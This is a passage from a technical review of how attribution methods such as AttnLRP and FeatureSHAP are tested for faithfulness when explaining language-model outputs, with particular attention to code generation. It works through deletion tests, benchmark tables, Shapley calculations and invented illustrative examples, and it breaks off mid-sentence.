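Achtibat and colleagues ran two deletion tests on Llama 2-7B. For the first test, they added a final layer to the model and trained only that layer to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 93 percent accuracy. For the second, the model predicted the next word of a Wikipedia article from the first 512 tokens. They used 4,000 random samples.

They also used Mixtral 8x7B and Flan-T5-XL to compare attributions with marked answers in SQuAD v2, a dataset of questions about short passages. In each SQuAD column below, the first figure is the share of questions for which the highest-scoring token was in the answer. The figure in brackets is the overlap between the answer and all text with positive scores, where 1 is a perfect match.

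| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia | SQuAD v2, Mixtral | SQuAD v2, Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 (0.09) | 0.03 (0.08) |
| Input times gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 (0.44) | 0.10 (0.16) |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 (0.24) | 0.05 (0.09) |
| Grad-CAM | −0.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 (0.72) | 0.81 (0.70) |
| Attention Rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.08) |
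| Attention Rollout with gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, Grad-CAM weights the last layer's attention by its gradient, and AtMan, a perturbation method, suppresses tokens inside the attention layers. AttnLRP has the largest gap in both deletion tests, and the standard errors are at most 0.15, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Its lead is less consistent on SQuAD, where AtMan's positive scores matched the answer better than AttnLRP's on Mixtral, and Attention Rollout with gradients found the answer as often as AttnLRP on Flan-T5.

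The attention rules account for about half of AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP in the deletion tests. When Achtibat and colleagues replaced only CP-LRP's attention rules with AttnLRP's, CP-LRP's deletion-test gap rose from 1.72 to 2.09 on IMDB and from 7.85 to 9.49 on Wikipedia. AttnLRP's rule for the gated feed-forward blocks accounts for the rest of the advantage. On Mixtral, the new attention rules raised the share of answers found from 50 to 70 percent, and the feed-forward and router rules account for the rest of the increase.

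Achtibat and colleagues say that the SQuAD test measures plausibility. They assume that the model relies only on the marked answer, which they concede is not entirely accurate but consider good enough to show a trend. They left out questions that the model got wrong, so the test can't show what the attributions look like when the model makes a mistake. A method that only looked for copies of the output word in the passage would also do well. On code, such a method would trace every `word` in the program to the `word` in the example function, whether or not the example affected the output.

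### Newer models and longer outputs

The 2024 tests used models that are now old, and each test explained a single word or a short answer. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested LTP, a method closely related to AttnLRP, on Llama 3.1 8B. LTP passes the output token's stored weights backward through the network and multiplies the result by the input embeddings. It uses AttnLRP's softmax rule and, by default, divides influence in the same proportions. The results are therefore relevant to AttnLRP's rules, although the comparison did not include AttnLRP itself.

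Jantsch and colleagues measured disruption by blanking out the top-ranked tokens and recording how much of the correct next token's probability remained. They measured recovery the same way, but blanked out everything except the top-ranked tokens. The table shows the area for recovery minus the area for disruption. Known 1000 consists of short factual sentences for the model to complete.

| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD v2 | IMDb |
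|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

On SQuAD, where the answer is in one place, averaging the attention weights worked almost as well as LTP. LTP's advantage was much larger on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. Code probably involves both situations, since a function name may come from one place in the prompt while the structure of a loop may draw on several.

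Liang and colleagues ran the most recent test of AttnLRP itself, on long answers by Qwen3-8B that include the model's reasoning. They took the 1,243 examples and the deletion test from *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (2026), which introduced FlashTrace, a method that traces importance back through a chain of reasoning. The test replaces prompt tokens with an end-of-text token in 20 steps, starting with the highest-ranked, and recomputes the log probability of the same response after each step. It rescales the results so the full prompt scores 1 and the fully masked prompt scores 0.

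The area under this curve is called RISE, and lower is better. An order that lowered the score in equal steps would get 0.5. *Tracing the Evidence* points out that RISE depends only on the ranking. A second measure, MAS, also penalises any mismatch between the share of attribution remaining and the share of the score remaining. An attribution that gave one token 90 percent of the total would do badly on MAS if masking that token lowered the score by only 20 percent.

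| Task (RISE) | Perturbation | Information Flow Routes | AttnLRP | FlashTrace | DeltaTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding 2 hidden items | 0.0945 | 0.0747 | 0.1955 | 0.0682 | 0.0723 |
| Finding 8 hidden items | 0.4986 | 0.3709 | 0.3766 | 0.3519 | 0.4286 |
| Following a variable through 10 assignments | 0.4663 | 0.1526 | 0.3573 | 0.1427 | 0.1403 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 0.1333 | 0.0745 | 0.1548 | 0.0331 | 0.0275 |
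| MoreHopQA (combining facts) | 0.2489 | 0.1455 | 0.2857 | 0.1281 | 0.0703 |
| MATH (mathematical problems) | 0.3802 | 0.3537 | 0.3684 | 0.3487 | 0.2321 |

AttnLRP did poorly. It had the worst RISE of all seven methods on four of the 13 tasks, and both Information Flow Routes and FlashTrace beat it on all 13. It beat the simple perturbation method on only seven. DeltaTrace, which Liang and colleagues developed, had an advantage because it divides up the same change in log probability that the test measures. AttnLRP was designed to divide logits, and it may have scored worse because of this mismatch. But neither DeltaTrace's advantage nor the mismatch fully explains why Information Flow Routes and FlashTrace did better than AttnLRP on every task.

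AttnLRP did better on a separate measure. On HotpotQA, Liang and colleagues ranked sentences by their summed positive scores and checked whether the top-ranked ones, up to 30 percent of the text, included every fact needed for the answer. AttnLRP succeeded on 87.5 percent of the 48 questions, the best result of any method, although its RISE was the worst. It led by only one question, so it's safer to say that it was among the best. Its scores may identify the right sentences while ranking the individual words badly. Poor word rankings would matter less to a programmer interested in whole prompt sections, but finding the annotated facts does not prove that the model depended on them.

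Information Flow Routes, a method that follows the most influential computations through the network, beat AttnLRP on every task tested by Liang and colleagues. But it did worse than random rankings on two of the three datasets tested by Jantsch and colleagues. The two groups used different models, output lengths and ways of removing tokens, and any of these differences could have reversed the result. A method's rank in one deletion benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how well it would do on code.

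### Prompts with holes

The main objection to deletion tests is that a prompt with words removed is unlike the model's training data. Removing "lower-case" and "same" from the requirement leaves "Treat upper-case and letters as the." If the logit of `lower` then falls, the cause may be the loss of necessary information or the garbled sentence. Example code is even more fragile, because removing a colon or the word `for` leaves a program that won't run, and broken code in the prompt may make the model more likely to generate broken code.

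Each way of removing a token has a drawback. Deleting it shifts the positions of all later text. Replacing it with an end-of-text token keeps the positions, but that token is unusual in the middle of a requirement. In a model like Llama, a token with a zero embedding still takes some attention away from the remaining tokens, because its key in the first layer is also zero, which makes its score before the softmax 0, and $e^0 = 1$.

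Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for faithfulness: the scores must predict the effect of an intervention (agreement), and training must have prepared the model for the altered input (validity). In their view, gradient methods generally fail on agreement and methods that remove tokens fail on validity. An ordinary deletion test of LRP therefore checks only a weak form of agreement, because it uses only the ranking of the scores, and it may do so on inputs that training has not prepared the model for.

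To address this, they trained their own model, Steerling-8B, on masked inputs from the start. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned existing models on masked inputs to similar effect. A team could fine-tune a code model this way, but they would then be testing the fine-tuned model, which may use its prompts differently from the original.

Other remedies work with an unchanged model. Achtibat and colleagues compare the two removal orders because both runs damage the input. Taking the difference cancels the effect of this damage if every removal lowers the logit by the same amount, but not if the top-ranked tokens are also the ones whose removal damages the text most. An attribution that ranks brackets and line breaks highly could then score well mainly because removing them first breaks the example code.

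Jantsch and colleagues removed tokens only within the passage or review, to keep the text just before the answer intact. They also checked LTP's scores for internal components against activation patching, which overwrites a component's value and measures the change in the output, and found a correlation of 0.80 over 1,024 attention heads. The equivalent for a prompt would be to replace a section with a different but natural one, such as "Treat upper-case and lower-case letters as different." This leaves no gap in the prompt, but it measures an instruction's effect relative to another instruction rather than to no instruction, as a deletion test does.

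Removing larger units also helps. Walker and Ewetz deleted whole sentences in their tests of CAGE, and tests on code prompts can delete whole sections. Prompts with a task and no example function are common. Deleting the task description is more questionable, because a request with only an example and an output format is unusual.

### Rescoring and regeneration

A deletion test can measure the effect of removing prompt text in two ways. Rescoring keeps the original program and recomputes its probability under the altered prompt, which shows how much the deleted text contributed to that probability. In regeneration, the model writes a new program from the altered prompt, and the tester runs it against unit tests to see whether the model can still write a working program without the deleted text.

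*LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* used rescoring, with one word removed at a time, to obtain attributions for Python scripts. *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) used regeneration to study the effect of including test cases in the prompt. It reports pass@1, the chance that a single generated program passes all the tests, and pass@5, the chance that at least one of five does. Both rose for every model when the prompt contained test cases, even when the instructions told the model not to use them. The test cases therefore affected correctness, but these scores don't show which lines of code they shaped.

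The two measurements can give opposite results. Deleting the example function from the `unique_words` prompt may lead the model to use a different loop and other variable names. The original program then becomes much less likely, although the new program works just as well. Deleting the requirement could have the reverse effect. Suppose the probability of `lower` drops from 0.84 to 0.40 and nothing else changes. The program's log probability falls by only $\ln(0.84/0.40) \approx 0.74$, less than many variable name changes would cause. But up to 60 percent of the new programs might treat "Apple" and "apple" as different words and fail a test.

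Rescoring the original program is the right test of whether LRP scores are faithful, because the scores concern the tokens the model actually wrote, given the prefix it had already written. Generating new text would change those tokens, which would break Nguyen's rule that a test must keep the fixed parts fixed. Because LRP starts from logits, a careful tester would record the change in the program's logits as well as in its log probability.

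Regenerating the program after a deletion is a more direct test of what a programmer wants to know before editing a prompt, but the results are noisy. With 20 new programs per prompt and a pass rate near 50 percent, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, so small effects cannot be distinguished from chance. A different early token can also lead the model to write a program that has little in common with the one whose attributions are being tested.

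Rescoring and regeneration also differ when the deleted text is the instruction to return only code. Without that instruction, the model might begin with "Here is the function". Rescoring would show a lower probability for the first token, `def`, and perhaps for no other token, while regeneration would produce an answer that a program expecting pure code might reject.

### A requirement stated twice

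Long prompts often repeat themselves. Suppose a programmer worries that the model will overlook the requirement and mentions it again under the output format:

```
REQUIREMENT
Treat upper-case and lower-case letters as the same.

OUTPUT FORMAT
Return only the code, with no explanation.
Make sure that the comparison ignores case.
```

Suppose also that LRP assigns 2.5 of the 14 points for `lower` to the requirement and 2.5 to the reminder. Rescoring might then give these results, invented for illustration:

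| Deleted text | Logit that the relevances predict | Measured logit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 14 |
| The requirement | 11.5 | 13.9 |
| The reminder | 11.5 | 13.9 |
| Both | 9 | 9 |

Deleting the requirement changes almost nothing, although its relevance is high, because the other sentence is enough on its own. As with two words that are each enough to raise a logit, the relevances predict only the effect of deleting both sentences. A tester who deleted only one could wrongly conclude that the model ignores case-related instructions.

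A cumulative deletion test handles this better because it removes one sentence and then the other. The logit stays near 14 after the first deletion and falls to 9 after the second. An attribution that ranks both sentences highly does well on this test because the fall comes early. Scores from single deletions would be close to zero for both sentences, placing them near the bottom of the ranking and delaying the fall. Before testing sections separately, it is therefore sensible to look for repeated information, including example code or test cases that demonstrate a written requirement, and to delete the overlapping pieces together as well as separately.

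### Testing whole sections

For a programmer, the most useful test compares the relevance of each prompt section with the effect of deleting it. The tester deletes one section and its heading, recomputes the log probability of the original program, and subtracts the result from the original value. The tester then restores that section before deleting the next one.

This example uses a hypothetical version of the `unique_words` prompt that has no reminder about case and has a fifth section asking the model to keep the words in their original order. The figures below are again invented. The relevances are signed, not normalised per output, and summed over all the program's tokens.

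| Section | Tokens | Summed relevance | Mean relevance | Fall in log probability | Fall per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 20 | 40 | 2.0 | 9 | 0.45 |
| Requirement | 10 | 30 | 3.0 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Example function | 50 | 60 | 1.2 | 8 | 0.16 |
| Word order | 8 | 12 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Output format | 12 | 6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.10 |

Relevance and log probability have different scales, so it makes sense to compare rankings. Spearman's rank correlation is

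$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of sections and $d_i$ is the difference between a section's two ranks. Summed relevance puts the example function first and the task second, while the fall in log probability puts them the other way round. The remaining ranks agree, so the squared differences add up to 2 and $\rho$ is $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$.

#### Matching the score to the deletion

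Deleting a section removes all its tokens at once, so the fall should be compared with the sum of their scores. Comparing it with the mean relevance instead lowers $\rho$ to 0.5, mostly because of the example function. Its 50 tokens have little relevance on average, but deleting all of them has a large effect. The mean should be compared with the fall per token. Those two columns of the table have the same order, so $\rho$ is 1 without any change to the attribution.

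The section scores of Huang and colleagues are means, so comparing them with the effect of deleting whole sections would make them look less faithful whenever a long section had a large total effect. Comparing them with the fall per deleted token would be fairer but still rough, because their formula also discards signs and weights every output token equally.

#### What five sections can show

A correlation of 0.9 is weaker evidence than it seems when there are only five sections, because they can be ranked in only 120 ways. One ranking matches a given order perfectly and four others differ from it by a single swap of neighbours, so a random ranking reaches 0.9 or more in 5 of 120 cases, or about 4 percent. A perfect match happens by chance in 0.8 percent of cases. Any correlation below 0.9 on a single prompt is therefore weak evidence.

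Averaging over many prompts can give stronger evidence than a single prompt. For five sections, the correlations of random rankings have a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaged over 50 independent prompts, the standard error would be about 0.07, so a mean correlation of 0.3 would be far above chance. But prompts built from the same template are not fully independent. If the task description always matters most, an attribution method could score well by always ranking it first, regardless of the program.

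A random ranking is also too weak a baseline, because long sections tend to have more total relevance and deleting them tends to lower the log probability more. In the table, ranking the sections by token count alone gives a correlation of 0.6 with the fall in log probability. An attribution should predict that fall better than section length does before anyone treats it as informative.

Rank correlations can also make an attribution look worse than it is. In the activation-patching check of Jantsch and colleagues, the rank correlation over all 1,024 attention heads was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and their order was mostly noise. Among the heads that had an effect, it was 0.905. Similarly, a prompt with two important sections and three irrelevant ones could produce a low correlation even if the attribution identified both important sections. Reporting the size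 of each drop alongside the correlation helps, as does checking whether the section with the largest relevance is also the one whose deletion causes the largest drop.

No published deletion test of relevance propagation appears to use generated code. The nearest evidence comes from two sources. In the variable-tracking tasks of Liang and colleagues, the model reads a series of assignments but doesn't write a program. In the work on Python scripts for building regulations, researchers rescored code but did not use LRP. Compute requirements don't explain the lack of tests, since the deletion side of the test above needs only six forward passes per program.

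## Tests in which the right answer is known

Testers can build inputs for which they know beforehand which text matters to the model's prediction, which they don't know in a deletion test. An input might include a word the model needs to make the right prediction, or text that cannot matter, such as a sentence about zebras in a request for a sorting function. A faithful attribution should give the necessary word a high score and the irrelevant text a score close to zero.

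### Finding the subject of a verb

Arras and colleagues tested several attribution methods on subject-verb agreement. After "The keys to the old cabinet", for example, a model should prefer "are" to "is" because the subject is "keys", although the nearest noun is singular. Every sentence in their benchmark has one to four such misleading nouns between the subject and the verb. A model that picks the right form has probably used the subject, so they expect attribution methods to identify the subject as the evidence.

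The attributions were computed for the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, $\ell_{\text{are}} - \ell_{\text{is}}$, instead of for a single logit. Anything in the sentence that raises both logits equally cancels out, leaving only what favours the plural.

The sentences come from Wikipedia. Arras and colleagues found the subjects with an automatic parser and kept about 28,600 sentences for each model. An earlier benchmark had used the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even if it belonged to a different verb. One method scored about 0.60 on GPT-2 small when judged against those subjects and 0.81 when judged against the corrected ones. A mistake in the "known" answer can therefore make a good method look unfaithful.

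The six models chose the right verb form in 92 to 97 percent of cases, and the evaluation covers only those cases. It compares AttnLRP and CP-LRP, which the paper simply calls LRP, with three other methods:

- ALTI-Logit also divides up the logit and treats the attention weights as constants, but it doesn't trace the contributions of the feed-forward blocks back to individual input tokens.
- Gradient scores each token by the size of its gradient.
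- Input times gradient is the ordinary version, without the modifications that turn it into LRP.

In the table, the first figure is the share of sentences in which one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject. The figure in brackets is the share of all positive relevance that fell on the subject.

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
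|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.78 (0.26) | 0.64 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.32) | 0.78 (0.35) | 0.88 (0.39) | 0.89 (0.36) |
| CP-LRP | 0.69 (0.21) | 0.56 (0.19) | 0.74 (0.37) | 0.82 (0.41) | 0.69 (0.22) | 0.75 (0.24) |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.87 (0.34) | 0.89 (0.40) | 0.69 (0.29) | 0.61 (0.27) |
| Gradient | 0.78 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.18) | 0.59 (0.26) | 0.58 (0.27) | 0.28 (0.15) | 0.28 (0.14) |
| Input times gradient | 0.29 (0.10) | 0.21 (0.08) | 0.26 (0.15) | 0.32 (0.20) | 0.37 (0.18) | 0.38 (0.19) |
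| Random | 0.08 (0.04) | 0.08 (0.04) | 0.28 (0.15) | 0.28 (0.15) | 0.24 (0.13) | 0.24 (0.13) |

The best evidence for relevance propagation here is its improvement over ordinary input times gradient. AttnLRP uses the same backward pass but treats a few parts of the formulas as constants. On Llama-3.2-1B, those changes raise the success rate from 37 percent, not far above chance, to 88 percent.

AttnLRP is clearly the best method on the Llama models, but CP-LRP does better on both GPT-2 models. Arras and colleagues cannot explain the reversal, since the architectures share most of their components. Current open code models such as Qwen2.5-Coder are built more like Llama than GPT-2, which is a reason to prefer AttnLRP for them. But while the cause of the reversal is unknown, a good result on Llama does not guarantee a good result on another model family.

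Arras and colleagues also checked the signs of the scores, assuming that the subject should have positive relevance and every other token zero or negative relevance. Random scores get 50 percent of tokens right, while AttnLRP got only 33 to 41 percent. Many tokens outside the subject must therefore have had positive relevance, and Arras and colleagues conclude that the assumption was wrong. The gradient method did worst, with 4 percent on BERT, because the size of a gradient is never negative. It could only be right about the subject, which is about 4 percent of a typical BERT input.

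### From one word to a whole program

A method that merely looks for copies of the output word could pass a test in which the model copies its answer from a passage, but it would fail the agreement test, because "are" doesn't appear in "The keys to the old cabinet". The agreement test is still much easier than explaining a program. Half of the Llama inputs have nine tokens or fewer, and the longest has 60. The output is one token, a person wrote the text before it, and the subject is nearly always a single token.

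A section's length affects its total relevance because the relevance on other words adds up. On Llama-3.2-1B, the subject holds 39 percent of the positive relevance and the rest is spread over about ten other tokens, so the subject has roughly six times as much relevance as an average token around it. If that ratio also held in a long prompt, a 50-token section without the word that determined the output would have a far larger sum than a short requirement that contained it. AttnLRP could therefore pass the agreement test and still mislead a programmer who compares section sums.

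The choice of starting score also limits how far these results apply. Huang and colleagues started from the logit of each code token, not from a difference between two logits. Nguyen's experiments with another method showed that rankings can change a great deal with the score, so a method that works for a logit difference may not work for a single logit.

A similar test for code would be easy to build. In the `unique_words` prompt, the example function is called `count_words`, which makes `count` a misleading candidate for the new function's name. After the model has written `def`, a tester could apply the attribution method to the difference between the logits of `unique` and `count` and check whether the name in the task scores highest. An arbitrary name such as `zorp_words` would be better, because the model could not have learned it from its training data. The tester could then lengthen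 the prompt step by step to find the point at which the name no longer scores highest. This test would cover names, which are determined by a specific piece of text in the prompt, but there may be no such text for the indentation of a loop.

### Prompt parts as players

The closest existing test on code, which Vitale and colleagues developed for FeatureSHAP, uses text known to be irrelevant. FeatureSHAP explains generated code by removing parts of the prompt and having the model write the program again.

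FeatureSHAP is based on Shapley values. The players are parts of the prompt, such as the task description or a single requirement, and each part's score is the average amount it adds when it joins a group of other parts:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, $S$ is a group of parts that excludes $i$, and the fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $i$. The value $v(S)$ is the similarity between the original program and the one the model writes when given only the parts in $S$. Vitale and colleagues measure similarity with CodeBLEU, which compares short runs of tokens, syntax trees and data flow between variables.

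Take a prompt that consists only of the task and the requirement from the `unique_words` example, with these invented similarities:

| Parts in the prompt | Similarity to the original program |
|---|---|
| Task and requirement | 1.0 |
| Task only | 0.8 |
| Requirement only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 |

If the task is added first, it contributes $0.8 - 0.1 = 0.7$. If it is added second, it contributes $1.0 - 0.2 = 0.8$. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.75. The requirement contributes 0.1 if added first and 0.2 if added second, so its Shapley value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.9, the difference between the full prompt and the empty one. Rescaled to sum to 1, they are 0.83 and 0.17.

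The requirement to ignore case scores low because leaving it out changes only one line of the program, although the new program would then treat "Apple" and "apple" as different words. Counting passed tests would detect this error, but Vitale and colleagues decided against that method because the original program and the new one may both fail, which would make every part of the prompt look irrelevant.

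#### Shapley values in theory and in the experiments

The number of groups doubles with every added part, so seven parts require 128 programs. *llmSHAP* (2025) notes that Shapley values and language models each require a lot of computation, and describes the compromises needed to combine them. One has to decide, for instance, how to represent a missing part. *Shapley Values*, a textbook chapter, replaces it with a value from another randomly drawn example. FeatureSHAP deletes the text, and Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting prompts may be unlike the model's training data.

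To save computation, FeatureSHAP follows Horovicz and Goldshmidt's *TokenSHAP* (2024), which treats single tokens or short strings as players and estimates their values from a random sample of groups. In their experiments, however, Vitale and colleagues set the sampling ratio to zero, which left only the "essential" groups, those with exactly one part missing. For code generation, they tested an average of seven groups per prompt.

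With so few groups, a part's score is the average similarity when it is present minus the similarity when it is missing. This ranks the parts in the same order as leave-one-out, so it also misses a requirement that the prompt states twice. If the task is always present and similarity drops from 1.0 to 0.8 only when both sentences are removed, each sentence has a Shapley value of 0.1 but a leave-one-out score of zero.

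### Injecting irrelevant text

Vitale and colleagues inserted one irrelevant piece of text, about as long as the prompt's other parts, at a random position in each prompt. In one version of the test, the text was a nonsensical sentence from a pool of 20, such as one about zebras that navigate caves by sonar. In a harder version, it was a piece of another programming task, such as an instruction to implement binary search inserted into a prompt about strings.

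The test included only prompts for which the model's output was identical, character for character, with and without the added text. The score is the share of the total attribution that falls on the added text, so lower is better. The prompts came from BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python tasks. The models were GPT-4.1-nano, a small closed model, and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

Vitale and colleagues used three baselines. The first assigned random scores. The second, TokenSHAP, scored single tokens, and they summed these scores over each part. In the harder version, they also asked GPT-5-mini to read the prompt and the program and estimate the importance of each part. The table shows mean scores for code generation.

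| Added text | Model | Prompts kept | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP | GPT-5-mini | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Qwen 3B | 245 | 0.011 | 0.044 | – | 0.168 |
| Nonsense | Qwen 7B | 395 | 0.021 | 0.047 | – | 0.161 |
| Nonsense | Qwen 32B | 341 | 0.010 | 0.054 | – | 0.167 |
| Nonsense | GPT-4.1-nano | 127 | 0.029 | 0.102 | – | 0.180 |
| Other task | Qwen 3B | 114 | 0.009 | 0.067 | 0.028 | 0.157 |
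| Other task | Qwen 7B | 210 | 0.018 | 0.096 | 0.022 | 0.170 |
| Other task | Qwen 32B | 145 | 0.018 | 0.098 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| Other task | GPT-4.1-nano | 54 | 0.025 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.163 |

FeatureSHAP's median was zero in every row. Vitale and colleagues repeated the test on models that summarise existing Python functions and got similar results. FeatureSHAP averaged 0.017 to 0.049, TokenSHAP 0.041 to 0.123 and random scores 0.163 to 0.194.

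These numbers overstate how well FeatureSHAP performs, because the test keeps only prompts for which removing the added text gives back the same program, with a similarity of 1. That removal is also one of the few that FeatureSHAP tries when it computes its scores. Removing any other part can't give a similarity above 1, so the added text must rank last or tie for last. The small scores that remain may come from ties or from randomness in generation. The test would be harder with a full Shapley calculation, which uses every combination of parts, because the added text might change the program when other parts are missing.

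TokenSHAP has no such guarantee because it removes single tokens. Deleting "sonar" from the zebra sentence may change the program even if deleting the whole sentence does not. FeatureSHAP may outperform TokenSHAP partly because the unit it removes matches the unit used in the test.

The result for GPT-5-mini is more worrying. Without observing how the tested model reacted to a changed prompt, it came close to FeatureSHAP on the Qwen models and had a lower mean on GPT-4.1-nano, although that difference was not statistically significant. Vitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-5-mini can detect the added text because it doesn't fit the rest of the prompt. If so, an attribution can pass the test by being merely plausible. They also describe a low score on irrelevant text as necessary but not sufficient, which applies to any method tested this way. For example, a method that ignored every English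 sentence and highlighted only example code would pass perfectly.

The kept prompts are also unusual. For GPT-4.1-nano, adding text from another task left the program unchanged in only 54 cases, fewer than 5 percent of the collection. The test excludes the cases where the added text changed the program, although a faithful method should have detected its influence there.

### What 37 practitioners thought

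Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people from their academic network, including 18 doctoral students, eight master's students and seven people from industry. Each rated six FeatureSHAP explanations of GPT-4.1-nano's output, three for generated code and three for summaries, on scales from 1 to 5.

The median rating was 4 for both faithfulness and usefulness, though for one code example the median for faithfulness was only 3. Several participants wrote that the highlighting helped them check whether the model had dealt with every requirement. One was worried about accepting code that did the highlighted things well and neglected the rest.

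The ratings of "faithfulness" measure what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. Participants judged whether the most strongly highlighted parts were also the most important, and they could rely only on their own idea of what the program needed. They did not rate random highlights or those of another method, so it is unclear how much of FeatureSHAP's rating of 4 was due to the method itself. Vitale and colleagues say they cannot claim that the highlights match the model's actual decision process.

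### FeatureSHAP and relevance propagation

FeatureSHAP and LRP both assign scores to parts of a prompt, but they answer different questions.

| | FeatureSHAP | Relevance propagation |
|---|---|---|
| What it explains | Similarity of newly written programs to the original | Logit of each token in the original program |
| Access needed | Prompts and outputs only | Weights and intermediate results |
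| Cost for one program | One new program per group of parts | One backward pass per code token |
| Unit | Prompt parts, chosen in advance | Tokens, which one can group afterwards |

FeatureSHAP regenerates the program after removing part of the prompt, so even a harmless change, such as a different loop, raises that part's score. LRP explains only the original program, so the two methods can rank parts of the prompt differently without either being wrong.

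Because FeatureSHAP needs only prompts and outputs, it also works on closed models. For code generation with GPT-4.1-nano, it took about 15 seconds and $0.002 per explanation, compared with 51 seconds and $0.015 for TokenSHAP, which tried about 142 altered prompts. FeatureSHAP's speed and low cost depend on removing one part of the prompt at a time. A full calculation for seven parts would require generating about 18 times as many programs.

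The choice of parts affects FeatureSHAP more than LRP. In FeatureSHAP, dividing a requirement in two changes the players, so the model has to write new programs and the scores of the other parts may change. With LRP, the token scores stay the same and are only added up differently. FeatureSHAP uses GPT-4.1-mini to divide code prompts. Over ten runs, its most frequent division came up 86 percent of the time on average, but only 20 percent of the time for some prompts.

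A survey participant wanted each part of the prompt linked to the piece of code it had influenced. FeatureSHAP can't provide this because it gives each part a single score for the whole program. LRP computes separate scores for every output token, so it can link parts of the prompt to specific pieces of code.

### The injection test for relevance propagation

The same idea would work for LRP, with a stricter rule for what counts as irrelevant. An identical program does not mean identical logits. If the zebra sentence lowers the logit of `lower` from 14 to 13.2 and the runner-up stays at 12, the model still writes `lower`, but the sentence did have an effect and deserves a negative score. A suitable test could go as follows:

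1. Generate a program from the original prompt.
2. Add an irrelevant sentence to the prompt, once nonsensical and once from another programming task.
3. Rescore the original program and keep the prompt only if the logit of every code token stays within a small tolerance, say 0.1.
4. Run LRP on the prompt with the added sentence and compute that sentence's score in the same way as for the other sections.
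5. Add a sentence that must matter, such as one that sets an arbitrary function name, and check that its score is high for the tokens of that name.

The last step would catch a method that passes by ignoring all added text. Unlike FeatureSHAP, LRP does not perform the removal used to select the prompts, so a low score from LRP would be real evidence.

LRP could fail even this version, with or without noise, because it can assign relevance to redundant tokens. Suppose an attention layer gives two tokens weights of 0.5 each, and both have a value of 4, so the output is 4. If one token is removed, the other takes over its weight and the output is still 4. CP-LRP nevertheless assigns a relevance of 2 to each value, and AttnLRP assigns 1. An added sentence that repeats information available elsewhere could therefore receive relevance, although the model would do just as well without it.

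#### Why the score would not be zero

The method of combining token scores would strongly affect the result, because magnitudes cannot cancel out. With Huang and colleagues' formula, the sentence would score zero only if each of its tokens had exactly zero relevance for every token of the program, which is almost impossible in a real model.

Zero is therefore the wrong target for magnitudes, and comparing the added sentence with the prompt's real sections would be more informative. If the added sentence about zebras averages 0.001 per token and the requirement averages 0.003, the formula separates them, but not by much. If the output format also averages 0.001, its relevance can't be distinguished from the added sentence's. Running the test on many prompts would give a noise level for each way of combining scores, and a programmer should not interpret a section's score that falls below it.

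Per-output normalisation would probably raise that level, because it gives `lower` the same weight as closing brackets and other tokens that hardly depend on the prompt. Keeping the prefix in the denominator would reduce the effect.

Whether a sentence's LRP score is the sum or the mean of its tokens' scores matters when comparing it with FeatureSHAP's scores, which are shares of a total. The comparable LRP figure is the sentence's summed share. Because this share tends to grow with the sentence's length, the fair baseline is the sentence's share of the prompt's tokens. A ten-token sentence in a 100-token prompt would have to score well below 10 percent to pass.

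Signed sums make it easier to reach zero, but a sentence whose large positive and negative scores cancel would also pass, so a tester should also report the magnitudes.

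## Comparisons with other methods and with programmers on code

Without a deletion test of LRP on generated code, agreement with other attribution methods and with programmers can support an attribution, but only if they would have been unlikely to agree on a wrong answer. For example, an attribution looks more credible if LRP, a second method and an experienced programmer all trace `.lower()` to the same requirement than if they point to three different sections. They could still agree on a wrong answer, because programmers share habits of reading a specification and many attribution methods share much of their mathematics.

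### The words that programmers marked

*Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (Kou, Chen and colleagues, 2024; first posted in 2023) is an early comparison of models with programmers. Two programmers read 1,138 short Python tasks from the HumanEval and MBPP benchmarks and marked the words they considered essential. On average, they marked seven of the about 30 words in a description. Nearly half of the marked words described properties, such as "first" or "all", and most of the others named operations or conditions.

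The models were GPT-4 and five open models with 1.3 to 6 billion parameters: InCoder, CodeGen, PolyCoder, CodeParrot and GPT-J. Kou and colleagues use "attention" for any score of a token's importance, and they computed it in twelve ways:

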